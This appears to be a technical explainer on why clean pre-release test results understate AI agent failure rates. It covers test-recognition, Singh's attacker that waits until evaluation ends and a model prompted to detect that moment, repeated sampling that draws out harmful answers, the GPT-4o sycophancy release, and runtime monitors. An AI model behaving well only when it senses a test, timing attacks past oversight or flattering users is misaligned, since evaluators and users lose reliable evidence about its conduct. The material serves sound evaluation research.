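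An agent's ability to recognise a test affects how to interpret a clean result only if recognition changes the agent's behaviour. Let r be the share of failures that the agent avoids only because it recognises the test. These hidden failures have the same effect as failures that the grader misses, so the bound rises from 7.2% to 7.2%/(1 − r). If the agent recognises 75% of the cases and behaves well in all of them because of this, r is 75% and the bound is 29%. If recognition changes its behaviour in only a tenth of those cases, r is 7.5% and the bound is 7.8%.

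Adding cases doesn't help if the agent recognises them all as tests. Kaur points out that if a model follows one strategy whenever it detects a test, all the tests together can reveal no more than that choice of strategy. Scores can also understate performance in real use, because an agent may be less careful with a scenario it takes for a game than with real files.

The developer can't estimate r from a suite with no failures. Estimating it requires a version of the agent that still fails some cases, and pairs of cases that differ only in how artificial they look. A higher failure rate on the more realistic cases would suggest that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

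### Attackers who wait and users who adapt

Singh proves a limit on what any test before release can guarantee against a patient attacker. The attacker can alter what an agent reads, such as the responses from its tools, but does nothing until the system passes its test. Up to that point, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no analysis of the test results can reveal the attack. If nobody inspects the next H sessions, the expected number of extra failures is at least

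H × (v − p) × (1 − γ),

where v is the failure rate under attack, p is the ordinary failure rate and 1 − γ is the chance that an unattacked system passes the test. Suppose the attack raises the failure rate from 1% to 50%, and unattacked systems pass 95% of the time. The attacker can then cause about 466 extra failures in 1,000 sessions. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also rejects more good systems.

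Singh tested the attack on a simulated banking agent. All 48 test histories ended in a pass. Each then continued through the same four tasks twice, once with the attacker active and once without. The attacker caused security violations in 96 of 192 tasks when active and in none of 191 when inactive.

An attacker has to know when the test is over. In a second experiment, Singh told a language model to cause violations and gave it a hint before each task that was right only 80% of the time. The model's average estimate of the probability that the test had ended was 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. With random hints, the figures were 14% and 49%. The model also caused more violations with the informative hints, but the 95% interval for the increase includes zero if the tasks with missing results are counted against the finding. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can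 detect the end of a test than that detecting it increases the harm. Because the model was told to attack, the experiment can't show whether a model would do so unprompted.

Ordinary users adapt too, without meaning harm. If an agent declines a request, they reword it or try again. If 5% of wordings lead to a failure, a user who tries 20 different ones has a 64% chance of finding at least one that fails. Repeating the same wording can also be enough. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they took 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Users who find an agent reliable on small jobs may also give it larger ones, so their use gradually moves away from what the suite tests. Singh's theorem doesn't cover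 these changes, because it concerns a deliberate attacker.

### Zeros in developers' reports

Singh also examined how developers report results of zero or near zero, taking one published claim each from eight companies. Three gave a count:

| Developer and model | Reported result | Exact 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 attempts at one task succeeded | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks solved, 30 attempts each | 53% |
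| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges solved, 5 to 30 attempts each | 21% |

These tests measure dangerous capabilities, so the bounds are upper limits on how often the model succeeds. The first is for a single attempt at one task. If the tested tasks were a random sample, the other two are for the share of similar tasks that the model would solve at least once in the stated number of attempts.

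The claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft didn't include the number of tests. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% defect rate for self-harm in Phi-4-Mini. Without the number of tests, a reader can't calculate a bound or tell whether the 0% is exact or rounded. Singh found no suitable claim from Mistral.

The audit's seven claims, all from 2025, show why a report should state the number of cases, the number of attempts at each and what counts as a failure. They don't show how common missing denominators are, because the audit covers one selected claim per company, and the same companies may report denominators elsewhere.

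### Forecasting rare failures at scale

A failure rate that looks small in a test can mean many failures in use. At a 1% failure rate, an agent fails about 10,000 times in a million conversations. Even at one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in those conversations. Bounding a rate that low would take about three million independent cases with no failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a much smaller test. Their method estimates the probability p that the model responds harmfully to each test request, even if it never does so in the test. It then converts each probability to a score,

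ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If we plot each score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher, the points at the top lie close to a straight line. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to rarer requests.

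Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. On a straight line, −log p then falls by a third each time the requests become ten times rarer:

| One request in | Has a p of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
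| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time.

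These forecasts assume that the pattern among the highest test scores continues among rarer requests, and that the test requests come from the same population as requests in actual use. Jones and colleagues met the second assumption by generating both sets of requests with the same model and instructions. They note that users and attackers may change their requests over time, and suggest building test sets from past usage or a small trial release.

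In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user messages marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. This is a reason not to rely on the method for real traffic, though the eleven failures aren't independent, since the models come from only two developers and answered messages from one collection.

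Their analysis suggests that this is because chance variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high, but a rare and dangerous kind of request that is missing from the test makes it too low. In one of their artificial examples, 0.32% of requests are of this kind. A test of 44 requests, about the size of the developer's suite, has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that forecasts become accurate, which greatly reduced the errors in their experiments. They warn that this training might lower the model's measured risk without making it safer.

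The developer can't apply the forecasting method to the 120 clean runs, because three runs of a case can't measure a small p and a measured p of zero has no finite score. Angell and colleagues offer a way to estimate p with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it is under the original model. About 500 samples can then estimate a probability of one in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which many developers who build on a commercial model don't have.

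Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast risk on requests they had set aside, and the forecasts matched well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every one of the 309 original requests had rewordings on both sides of the split. The match shows that the forecasts work for new wordings of known requests, but it doesn't show whether they work for new requests.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

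In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please people at the expense of good judgement is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

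Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a trial in which a small number of real users received the new model. Experienced staff also talked to it at length. The automated test results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model, but some of the staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, though OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users' approval than to the staff's concerns and released the update.

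Adding cases to the existing tests wouldn't have helped, because none of those tests measured sycophancy. Users noticed the change within days, so it was probably large, and running just 40 sycophancy cases on the old and new versions could well have revealed it.

The trial came closer to meeting the second and third premises than any hand-written suite could, since real users brought their own conversations to the model. But OpenAI graded it partly by thumbs-up ratings and by which answers users preferred, and a flattering model can do well on both. The training had also rewarded thumbs-up ratings, so the grading partly reused the training signal.

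The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI's monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in a hundred of them received a harmful reply in a week, that would be five million people.

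This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no failure rates. The company admits to a poor decision as well as a gap in the tests. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, offer some updates to volunteers first, and block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence rests on judgement and the measurements look good.

### Evidence from real use

Replaying past conversations tests the new version on more representative cases without exposing users to it. The developer draws a random sample of real sessions and has the new version respond at some point in each. If 300 sessions from different users produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% for the situations those users brought. Common situations appear more often in a random sample, so the developer doesn't need to weight them. However, the earlier turns come from the old version, and the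 user can't react to the new one's replies. Testing an agent that changes files also requires a safe copy of the user's system, which the developer may not be able to reconstruct.

A *staged release* gives the new version to a small share of users first, so their conversations develop naturally. It depends on the developer noticing failures. If the failure rate is 1% and users report only 5% of failures, the developer needs about 6,000 sessions for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report, and the agent will have failed about 60 times by then. Staged release is therefore better suited to faults that the developer can reverse than to those that cause lasting harm. Volunteers may be more experienced or forgiving than other users, so a random selection of users provides better evidence.

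Continued monitoring can detect changes that no test before release could, including new habits among users and attacks held back until after release. Singh tested an automatic monitor that permanently stops an agent when violations become too frequent. Over 48 simulated deployments of up to 24 tasks, the monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per deployment, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current reading. Part of that reduction came from the agent completing fewer tasks, about 12 on average instead of 24, but violations per completed task also fell, from 50% to 31%. The monitor raised no alarm in 48 deployments without an active attack, so the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 6%.

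Such a monitor needs reliable information about outcomes, and it acts only after some violations have occurred. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking how close the model comes to a harmful response, as measured by the highest estimated probability among recent requests. That could give a warning before the first failure, and updating the forecast with real traffic would make it less dependent on the original test set. For the file-deleting agent, a simpler precaution is to move deleted files to a recoverable folder, so the developer can learn the failure rate in use without users losing their work.
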